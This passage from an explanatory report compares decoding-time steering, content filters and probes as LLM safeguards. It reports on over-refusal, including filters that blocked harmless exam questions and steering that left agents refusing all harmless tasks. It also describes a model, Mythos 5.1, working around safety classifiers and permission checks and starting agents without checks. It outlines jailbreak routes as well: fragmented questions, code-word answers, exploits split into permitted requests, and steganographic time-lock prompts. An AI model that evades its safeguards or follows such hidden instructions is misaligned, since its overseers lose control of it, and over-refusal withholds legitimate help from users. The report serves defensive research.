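The study also helps explain the 80.30% over-refusal on XSTest that Banerjee and colleagues reported for Llama 2 with SafeDecoding. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that SafeDecoding raised over-refusal from 20.0% to 28.4% when a model judged the replies, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when they counted stock refusal phrases. Much of the apparent over-refusal may therefore come from replies that use a refusal phrase but still help. Based on the model-judged rates, SafeDecoding would wrongly refuse about 420 more of the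 5,000 alarming but harmless requests in the earlier example, instead of about 3,120. Their own method raised the model-judged rate only to 20.8%.

Other researchers have combined safety with speculative decoding on larger models. Wang and colleagues report that SecDecoding, with 1-billion-parameter helpers, runs up to 1.5 times as fast as ordinary generation. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a small safety classifier to the large model and rewrites passages the classifier flags. On harmless tasks, it ran 2.06 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.76 times as fast with a 70-billion-parameter one. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time on average against both models, which wrongly refused 10% and 12% of harmless requests, respectively.

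### Costs outside the calculation

Two-model methods need access to both models' probabilities, and usually need the models to share a vocabulary, because they compare the probabilities token by token. ALIGNBEAM avoids the need for a shared vocabulary by converting the safe model's tokens into text and then into the other model's tokens, but about 12% of the safe model's tokens have no single equivalent when the models come from different families. The safety patch needs only written answers from the safer model, but the patched model must accept lists of numbers as input.

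Steering also requires serving software that can change a model's hidden states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard vLLM doesn't let developers do this, and offers a plug-in that does, with a small slowdown. The plug-in needs a separate settings file for each model. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two common steering libraries don't yet support splitting large models across several processors in the way big deployments often require.

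SafeInfer adds a security cost, because the company has to protect the harm-tuned model on every machine that generates answers.

Changes to the serving software can also undo a safety result. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that accepting drafted tokens more loosely made models faster and barely affected ordinary benchmarks, but made attacks succeed much more often. Stricter checks on the early tokens removed up to 92.4% of the successful attacks and kept nearly all of the speed. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) detected no change in safety when the software always chose the large model's most likely token. A developer who turns on a faster setting needs to repeat the safety tests, even if the model and the steering method stay the same.

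Speed measurements go out of date. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that forcing a model to write in a fixed data format slowed a recent version of vLLM by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, while older estimates were at least 2. It recommends measuring again after any change to the software, the model or the workload.

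## How do content filters work, and how well do they do now?

The filters that Banerjee and Mukherjee call "context-blind" are among the simplest. Others read a whole conversation or even the model's hidden states. Leading AI companies now rely on filters of this second kind for subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### From word lists to probes

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any message that contains a forbidden word. It takes almost no computing, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But a list that includes "kill" blocks a question about how to kill a Python process, and it misses a request for a poison if the request uses none of the listed words.

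A small classifier is a neural network trained on texts labelled as harmful or harmless. It gives each message a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which messages are blocked. It can learn that "kill" is harmless in front of "process". Because it learns what counts as harmful from the labels, a company that changes its rules has to label new examples and retrain it.

A larger language model can instead judge a text against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from October 2025, takes the developer's policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. The developer can change the rules just by editing the policy. But writing out the reasoning takes time, and the earlier comparison of jailbreak judges showed that general chat models can miss most unsafe answers.

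Filters also differ in when they act. A filter that waits for the finished answer has the most text to judge, but it delays the response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of open guard model. The generative version judges a complete answer. The streaming version has one component that labels the user's prompt and another that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial, so the surrounding software can stop an answer mid-sentence.

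A guard that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts an example as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 500-token answer would have a 4.9% chance of being stopped. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead. The model writes the next sentence while the guard checks the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. At 50 tokens per second, holding back a 20-token sentence delays the text by at least 0.4 seconds, while holding back a 500-token answer delays it by at least 10 seconds.

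A probe uses the model's hidden state rather than the text. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability of harm. In the earlier two-number example, the unsafe average was (3, 1) and the safe one was (1, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) gives them totals of 2 and −2, or probabilities of 88% and 12%. CAST uses hidden states in much the same way to decide when to steer, while a filter uses the result to decide when to block.

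| Filter | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The words of a message | Before or after the model answers |
| Small classifier | A message, sometimes with the conversation around it | Before or after the model answers |
| Language model with a written policy | A message or conversation, plus the policy | Usually before or after the model answers |
| Streaming filter | The answer so far, often with the request | While the model answers |
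| Probe | The model's hidden states for the request and the answer so far | While the model answers |

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined a written policy, or "constitution", with two small, fast classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each subject. The team then translated and reworded these examples, turned some into jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the request, and the other reads the answer and predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful.

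The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

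The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a new set of classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the strict prototype, not this version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty.

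Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways around the 2025 design. An attacker can scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to put it back together, so the first classifier receives only harmless fragments. An attacker can also ask for an answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which seem harmless when a classifier checks the answer without the question. Such attacks make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack of this kind and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

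The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce the computing, the team put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to the better one.

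In the final version, a probe does the first check. It uses hidden states that Claude has already computed, so it adds very little computation. The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Training the probe was harder, because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange usually starts harmlessly. The team changed the method by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't get an exchange flagged. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. They also gave each position in the text a training weight proportional to *e* raised to its averaged score. For three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. Training therefore depends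 mostly on the most suspicious part of an exchange, and hardly penalizes the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines 55% of the probe's score with 45% of the separate classifier's. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe and a classifier together did better than two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes.

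The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| | Added computing, relative to the 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design (separate request and answer classifiers) | 100% | 18.7 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 (2 found) | 0.038% |
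| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The final version saves a lot of computing. If the 2025 design still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the final version would add about 0.8%, far less than a second full-size model running beside the first would add.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own measurement of the older design is 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final system would refuse about 50 of every 100,000 requests, including any that should be refused. That is very low, but the filter covers only a few kinds of weapon, while SafeInfer, which produced the 113 extra refusals in the earlier example, tries to prevent every kind of harm.

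The fall in jailbreaks is less certain, because the final system's rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, we would expect 3.7 successes in that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The guarded model and some of the questions also changed between rounds. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

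### Filters on the leading models of 2026

Anthropic now relies heavily on filters. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is limited to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November.

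In Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The probe and the model then decide together whether to block it. Most versions of the product send blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so users don't always get a refusal.

Outside testers had little success against this filter. The security company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. Anthropic calls jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

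An earlier episode shows that a company can repair a filter quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This figure is for a known attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

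OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the model's release, describes a similar system for Astra. OpenAI has used "activation classifiers", which read a model's internal activity as probes do, since GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement comes from training the model to refuse, so it doesn't measure how well the filters work.

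Both companies accept that strict filters obstruct legitimate work. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions fell back to the weaker model at least once. Interconnects wrote that the filters "appear quite sensitive".

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that the model's filters affect some tests much more than others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures, so the filters blocked at least 37.6% of these harmless exam questions. On an index of many tests, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A filter that barely changes a model's average score can still make the model much less useful to a biology student.

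Developers can change what a filter blocks without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5.1 also lets users look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has.

### Are these filters still "context-blind"?

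The criticism applies to keyword lists and partly to any classifier that reads one message at a time. The attack with code words worked because the 2025 answer classifier had no way to determine what the words stood for. The criticism doesn't apply to an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, or to a probe, which uses information the model has computed from the conversation.

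Banerjee and Mukherjee's strongest example is pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. They found that asking for an answer in pseudocode increased unethical responses by 2% to 38%, even in models with extensive safety training. But that experiment tested the models' own refusals rather than a separate filter. A filter trained on harmful pseudocode might recognise it, but someone would have to test this on a current filter.

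Critics also complain that filters block innocent requests, and the evidence supports this even for filters that read everything. More context doesn't establish what a user intends to do with a correct answer about a virus. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's false alarms are partly deliberate, because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model.

Even the best of these filters miss context from outside the conversation. Testers from the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The filter blocked requests that stated the goal, so in ten attempts the testers divided the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix for a flaw, a test of that fix, or an explanation of a documented feature. Six attempts produced no working exploit. In the other four, a weaker model supplied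 the critical steps. One of these four targeted Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021, and used new conversations for separate components.

No single request in such a series is harmful, so a filter that judged each conversation better wouldn't solve the problem. Steering has the same limitation, because the model's hidden states contain nothing from the user's other conversations. A company can instead connect conversations from the same account. OpenAI has improved how its safeguards use context across conversations, and it monitors higher-risk users over a wider context. That may help against a careless attacker, but less against someone who uses several accounts or several companies' models.

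### Other languages, open models and the model itself

A filter can only detect harm in languages it can process. Banerjee and Mukherjee note that safeguards often get weaker in low-resource languages and in messages that mix languages. Anthropic's training method includes translated examples, which should help. But its system card reports tests of harmful requests in only seven languages, all widely spoken, and these tests were run on the model without its extra filters. They are therefore poor evidence that Fable's filters would work in Tajik or Yoruba.

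Probes might do better than separate classifiers in low-resource languages, since the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues studied carried over to them. But CAST did poorly across languages, which suggests that the threshold for acting on that direction may not carry over.

A filter offers almost no protection against the person running an open model, because it is separate software that anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. A company that builds a product on an open model can still use a filter to protect its own service.

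A model can also evade a filter itself. In internal use, Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, plus others in which the model started other agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

### Can filtering work in theory?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient external filter can make every model safe. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

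The best-known puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small example with the number 77, which is 7 × 11, the solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can skip most of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and a theorem allows us to replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When the factors are hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another, and that more computers don't help.

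An attacker can use the solution of such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction, then hide the locked message in an ordinary-looking prompt. If "big" and "large" are equally likely in a sentence, choosing "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1. Enough of these choices can encode the whole message, and they look random because the message does. A model that recovers the message and runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

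The assumption about speed is realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be expensive to run and would itself have to be made safe. The proof also covers slower filters under stronger assumptions about the model. For example, if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual definition of efficient) can detect the prompts. Ball and colleagues also prove that when a filter rewords prompts, a hidden instruction can survive any rewording that a hidden watermark could survive.

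Ball and colleagues prove that filtering a model's answers, like filtering its prompts, can fail even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and plain instructions for building a bomb are much closer to that case.

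The theorems also show only that certain models exist, not that any company has built one. The model in the main proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the instructions in them. The researchers call this behaviour contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a flaw that had once seemed artificial.

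The main result doesn't cover probes, because it applies only to filters without full access to the model's architecture and weights. A model that has unlocked a harmful instruction must represent that instruction somewhere in its computation, where a probe might detect it. The proof doesn't show that a probe would succeed. It also sets no minimum on how many attacks get past the filters companies use today, which only testing can measure.

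## Is it better to steer, to filter, or to do both?

Steering changes what a model writes, while a filter controls whether the user sees it. Both can stop the same harmful answer, so a developer choosing between them must also consider how each fits into a working product. Permanent weight edits differ from decoding-time steering in several ways, so they have their own column in the table.

| | Decoding-time steering | Weight edit | Content filter |
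|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Hidden states or next-token probabilities | The weights | Text (hidden states for a probe) |
| What the user receives | A changed answer, often a refusal | A changed answer, often a refusal | A block, or another model's answer |
| Record of each decision | Only if the steering switches on and off | None | A label, often with a category |
| Adding a rule | New examples, then a search for the right strength | A new edit and a full retest | A new line of policy, or new labelled examples |
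| Risk to other abilities | Can make any answer worse | Can make any answer worse | Can block too much, but leaves other answers alone |
| Protects downloaded weights | No | Yes, until someone reverses it | No |

The choice between steering and filtering often depends on access to the model. A customer of a closed model can filter its text but can't reach its hidden states to steer it. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, faced a similar limit when they tried to make AI agents refuse harmful tasks by writing the first sentence of each answer for them. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, so they added a sentence to the end of the user's prompt instead. The position can matter a lot. An open Llama agent that operates websites refused 79.4% of harmful tasks with such a sentence at the start of its answer and 14.3% with one in the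 prompt.

Users seem to prefer a changed answer to a block. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals drew the most negative reactions of any way of declining, and partial help drew the least negative. This result favours steering only when it produces partial help, and most methods tested so far produce refusals. A changed answer is also harder to notice than a block. Someone who asks about a medicine may never learn that a safety system made the answer vaguer.

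When users appeal, a company can only review decisions it has recorded. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* give each text a label and a category, such as violence or copyright. A company can store these with the message, and a reviewer can overturn the block. Steering with a fixed vector involves no separate decision to log. Gated methods such as CLEAR produce a number for each request, but it doesn't show which rule the request supposedly broke.

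A filter that follows a written policy is the quickest to change. Other filters are slower, and the Qwen3Guard models, for instance, have no mechanism for adapting to a different policy. An engineer can compute a new steering vector in minutes, but then has to check every other behaviour it might affect.

Steering too strongly can make an agent refuse harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Hahm and colleagues steered their Llama web agent with a vector from a probe that separates harmful from harmless instructions. At a strength of 15, the agent refused 16.3% of harmful tasks and completed 69.4% of harmless ones. At 20, it refused 95.9% of harmful tasks and 98% of harmless ones, and completed none. A bad filter can also block too much, but each mistake leaves a blocked message that a developer can find.

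Only a weight edit stays with a model that people download, but later fine-tuning may weaken it. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless web tasks, the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 23.8% to 61.9%.

The best argument for filters is that a company can replace one quickly without affecting the model's abilities, such as its skill at mathematics. The case for steering is stronger where there is nothing sensible to block. In the conversation where Qwen reinforced a user's delusion, blocking one sentence would have helped little, and cutting off a distressed person could have done harm. Steering also suits a small company that can't afford to run a second model.

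### Studies that tested both

Few studies have tested a steering method and a filter on the same models and prompts, and there seems to be no published comparison of steering with the filters used on today's leading models. The two most complete comparisons have opposite results.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, applied seven kinds of jailbreak to the 520 AdvBench requests. Their own method, SafeProbing, is a filter that uses the model's own sense of what is harmful. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal. SafeProbing tests for this while the model is still writing. At a random 20% of tokens, the software adds "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far and computes

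L = −(average of log p over the tokens of "illegal and unethical")

where p is the probability the model gives each token. If L falls below 2, which means a typical probability above about 14%, the software stops the answer and sends a fixed refusal.

The timing of the checks matters because the signal fades. In one answer about identity theft, L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.07 in the middle of the instructions and 5.29 after a closing remark about protecting people. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking while the model wrote its answer stopped 96.0% of one type of jailbreak, compared with 28.8% when only the finished answer was checked. The team also trained a LoRA adapter on about 1,000 examples to make the signal clearer, and used it only for the checks. Without the adapter, the method still stopped 90.3% of three types of jailbreak on Qwen, compared with 93.1% with it.

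The table compares SafeProbing with SafeDecoding, which steers the first two tokens, and with two older filters, SelfEval and Backtranslation. SelfEval has the model judge its own answer. Backtranslation has the model infer what request could have led to the answer, then uses that inferred request to judge whether the original was harmful. Quality is the average Just-Eval score, on a scale from 1 to 5.

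| | Jailbreaks stopped: Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks stopped: Mistral-7B | Quality: Qwen2.5-7B | Quality: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.0% | 12.3% | 4.64 | 4.38 |
| SafeDecoding | 32.7% | 19.3% | 4.61 | 4.35 |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% | 4.48 | 4.02 |
| SelfEval | 80.1% | 93.6% | 4.51 | 4.12 |
| SafeProbing | 95.1% | 98.2% | 4.63 | 4.33 |

The filters stopped far more attacks than SafeDecoding, which hardly protected the models, though it preserved ordinary answers better than the two older filters did. SafeProbing blocked only 18 of XSTest's 250 safe questions on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, compared with 37 and 57 for Backtranslation. It made answers take 1.48 times as long. Checking only 5% of tokens cut this to 1.12 times and still stopped most attacks.

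This is good evidence against correcting two tokens and then stopping, but weaker evidence against steering in general, because the team tested no steering vectors. They also had to train SafeDecoding's expert models themselves. The judge was Llama Guard 3, which is itself a filter. If it had also been tested as a defense, it would have scored perfectly by blocking whatever it later judged harmful, so we can't tell from these results how well an ordinary guard model would have done. The attacks weren't designed to evade SafeProbing.

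Hahm and colleagues got the opposite result with agents that write and run code. Their method, PING, has GPT-4o propose opening sentences for the agent's answers, tests them on a few harmful and harmless tasks, and keeps the best. One chosen sentence began, "As a guide for positive and secure exchanges". With PING, five agents refused an average of 54% of harmful tasks, compared with 31% with a guard model called WildGuard and 17% with Llama Guard 3. But the team chose PING's sentences using tasks from the same benchmark, while the guards, both from 2024, had no such tuning. The guards also checked only the first step of each task. For the two closed agents, PING only added text to the prompt.

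These studies may mostly show that a method does better when its own developers have fitted it to the test.

### Filtering first, then steering

If a filter can recognise trouble, it can also decide when to steer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, built a system that works as follows:

1. The model writes, but the software holds back the latest 40 tokens so that the user doesn't see them yet.
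2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole answer so far.
3. If the guard finds it unsafe, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its earlier state.
4. The software asks the model to criticise its own answer, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This reflection fills the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.
5. The guard checks again, and the software repeats the process up to five times.

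They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with BeaverTails, a set of prompts for measuring safety. Without intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. They measured quality by how often the model's answers beat GPT-4o's.

| | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Roll back and simply try again | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Roll back, then use contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 |
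| Roll back, then reflect (CARE) | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The collapse in the first row is partly due to an extreme setting. The software subtracted a harmful model's full score for each token from the original model's score. If both models give an ordinary word a score of 10 and a nonsense word a score of 1, both words end up with zero, and the ordinary word is no more likely to be chosen than the nonsense word. The DExperts formula avoids this. The study's second always-on method, which uses the guard's ratings to choose tokens, gives a fairer comparison. Using it only after a rollback, rather than all the time, lowered harmful answers from 11.59% to 6.59% and raised quality from 53.12 to 56.20.

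Steering after detection therefore seems better than steering all the time. The main results don't show whether it is better than blocking, because they don't include a version that sends a fixed refusal when the guard detects a problem. Hu and colleagues call the correction invisible to the user, but the apology fills the buffer, so it presumably appears in the answer.

The user waits for 57 tokens on average, including the first 40, which takes a little over a second at 50 tokens per second. A larger buffer was a better use of waiting time than more attempts. With a larger buffer, the rate of harmful answers fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, whereas extra attempts with a 20-token buffer stopped reducing the rate at around 4.5%.

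The Qwen3Guard team used their streaming guard in CARE with Qwen3-4B as the model. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4. With reasoning switched on, the share of safe answers rose less, from 43.8% to 72.0%.

A simpler combination checks the prompt and, if it seems unsafe, sets the first words of the answer. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, uses gradients for the check. A gradient lists how changing each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given output. An earlier filter, GradSafe, computes the gradient for answering a prompt with "Sure" and measures how closely it matches the gradients for known unsafe prompts. Gradient-Controlled Decoding does this for both "Sure" and "Sorry", using ten safe and ten unsafe example prompts, and flags a new prompt only if both scores are high.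 It then starts the answer to a flagged prompt with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model finish it.

Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but that figure matches only the XSTest results. There, the number of safe questions wrongly flagged fell from 32 to 15 out of 250, while the number of unsafe questions missed rose from 10 to 18 out of 200. On ToxicChat, a larger set of real requests, false positives rose from 79 to 129. The published attack success rates are only the share of unsafe prompts that the check missed, so they don't show whether a model that starts with "Sorry" goes on to help anyway, as some did with SafeDecoding.

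The check added 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token on three models. This is surprisingly fast, since the method needs two gradients, and computing each one normally takes about three times as many operations as reading the prompt. The method also requires access to the weights, which rules out closed models.

The same study makes a small comparison between its own method and SCANS, which steers hidden states to reduce over-refusal. The published precision and recall imply that each method wrongly refuses about 15 or 16 of the 250 safe questions in XSTest, and that SCANS catches slightly more of the unsafe ones. The study reports false positives of 7.80% for SCANS and 3.33% for its own method, but the two percentages have different denominators. The same calculation from precision and recall gives SafeDecoding 203 wrongful refusals, or 81%, close to the 80.30% that Banerjee and colleagues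 found. Chiniya and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases, which can inflate the number of refusals.

### Passing a warning to the model

Customers of closed models can combine a filter with a change to the prompt. In *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a guard labels each request. The software blocks requests labelled unsafe and sends the rest to the model with a short safety report in front, even those labelled safe. The simple version uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model and a report of about 28 tokens. A slower version uses an agent that can search the request for suspicious names and patterns, and writes a report of roughly 185 to 320 tokens.

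Against an attack that uses citations to disguise AdvBench requests, the simple version cut DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate from 75% to 14%, and one form of the agent cut it to 3%. A multi-turn attack was much harder to stop. On Qwen3-Thinking, it succeeded every time without a defence, 69% of the time with the simple version, and 54% with that form of the agent. The study doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the blocks. It also doesn't test harmless requests, where a warning before every prompt could easily cause refusals.

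A wrong label from the guard may also reassure the model. In one example, a request for identity-theft methods was presented as an "educational framework". The guard labelled it safe, the report passed that label to the model, and the model praised the "ethically sound" framework and offered to improve it. The model might have done this without the report, but the safe label is unlikely to have made it more careful. When the agent identified the same request as suspicious, the model steered its answer toward prevention.

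### Two layers help only if they make different mistakes

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and so does a steering method. The share that gets past both is

(share the filter misses) × (share of those that steering also misses)

Suppose the filter and steering each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, steering misses 10% of the requests the filter missed, so 10% × 10% = 1% get through. If steering fails on exactly the same requests as the filter, 10% still get through. If it misses 40% of the requests the filter missed, 4% get through.

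The assumption that layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a single technique fails 1% of the time, while a stack of independent techniques fails once in ten billion. Real safety methods are unlikely to be so independent, since developers often build them from similar models and train them on similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

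Hahm and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they also ran PING and WildGuard together and counted a task as refused if either one stopped it. The last column shows what we would expect if the two made errors independently. The table leaves out GPT-4o-mini because it refused 37% of the tasks without any defence, and those refusals probably count for both layers.

| Harmful coding tasks refused | PING | WildGuard | Both | Both, if independent |
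|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 12.2% | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.9% | 32.6% | 38.9% | 52.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63.5% | 31.8% | 63.7% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.5% | 26.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |

On GLM-4, WildGuard alone blocked nearly a third of the tasks, but adding it to PING blocked almost no more than PING did alone. On Gemini, the combination did slightly better than expected if the two worked independently. WildGuard checks the agent's answer as well as the task, so an opening sentence about ethics could make it less likely to flag a harmful answer, though this is a guess.

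A probe and a text classifier may work better together than two text classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a text classifier, the two shared fewer mistakes than a pair of text classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

When either layer can refuse a request, independent layers wrongly refuse more harmless requests than layers that make the same mistakes. If each layer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, together they refuse nearly 4% if their mistakes are independent, but only 2% if their mistakes are the same. A developer can instead require both layers to agree before refusing, as Gradient-Controlled Decoding does with its two scores. Independent layers would then wrongly refuse only 0.04% of harmless requests, but if each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, together they would miss 19% instead of 1%.

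The layers fail less independently under attack than an ordinary test suggests, because attackers keep the prompts that get through and build on them. A developer can get a more realistic estimate of how well the layers work together by testing the second layer on attacks that have already got past the first.
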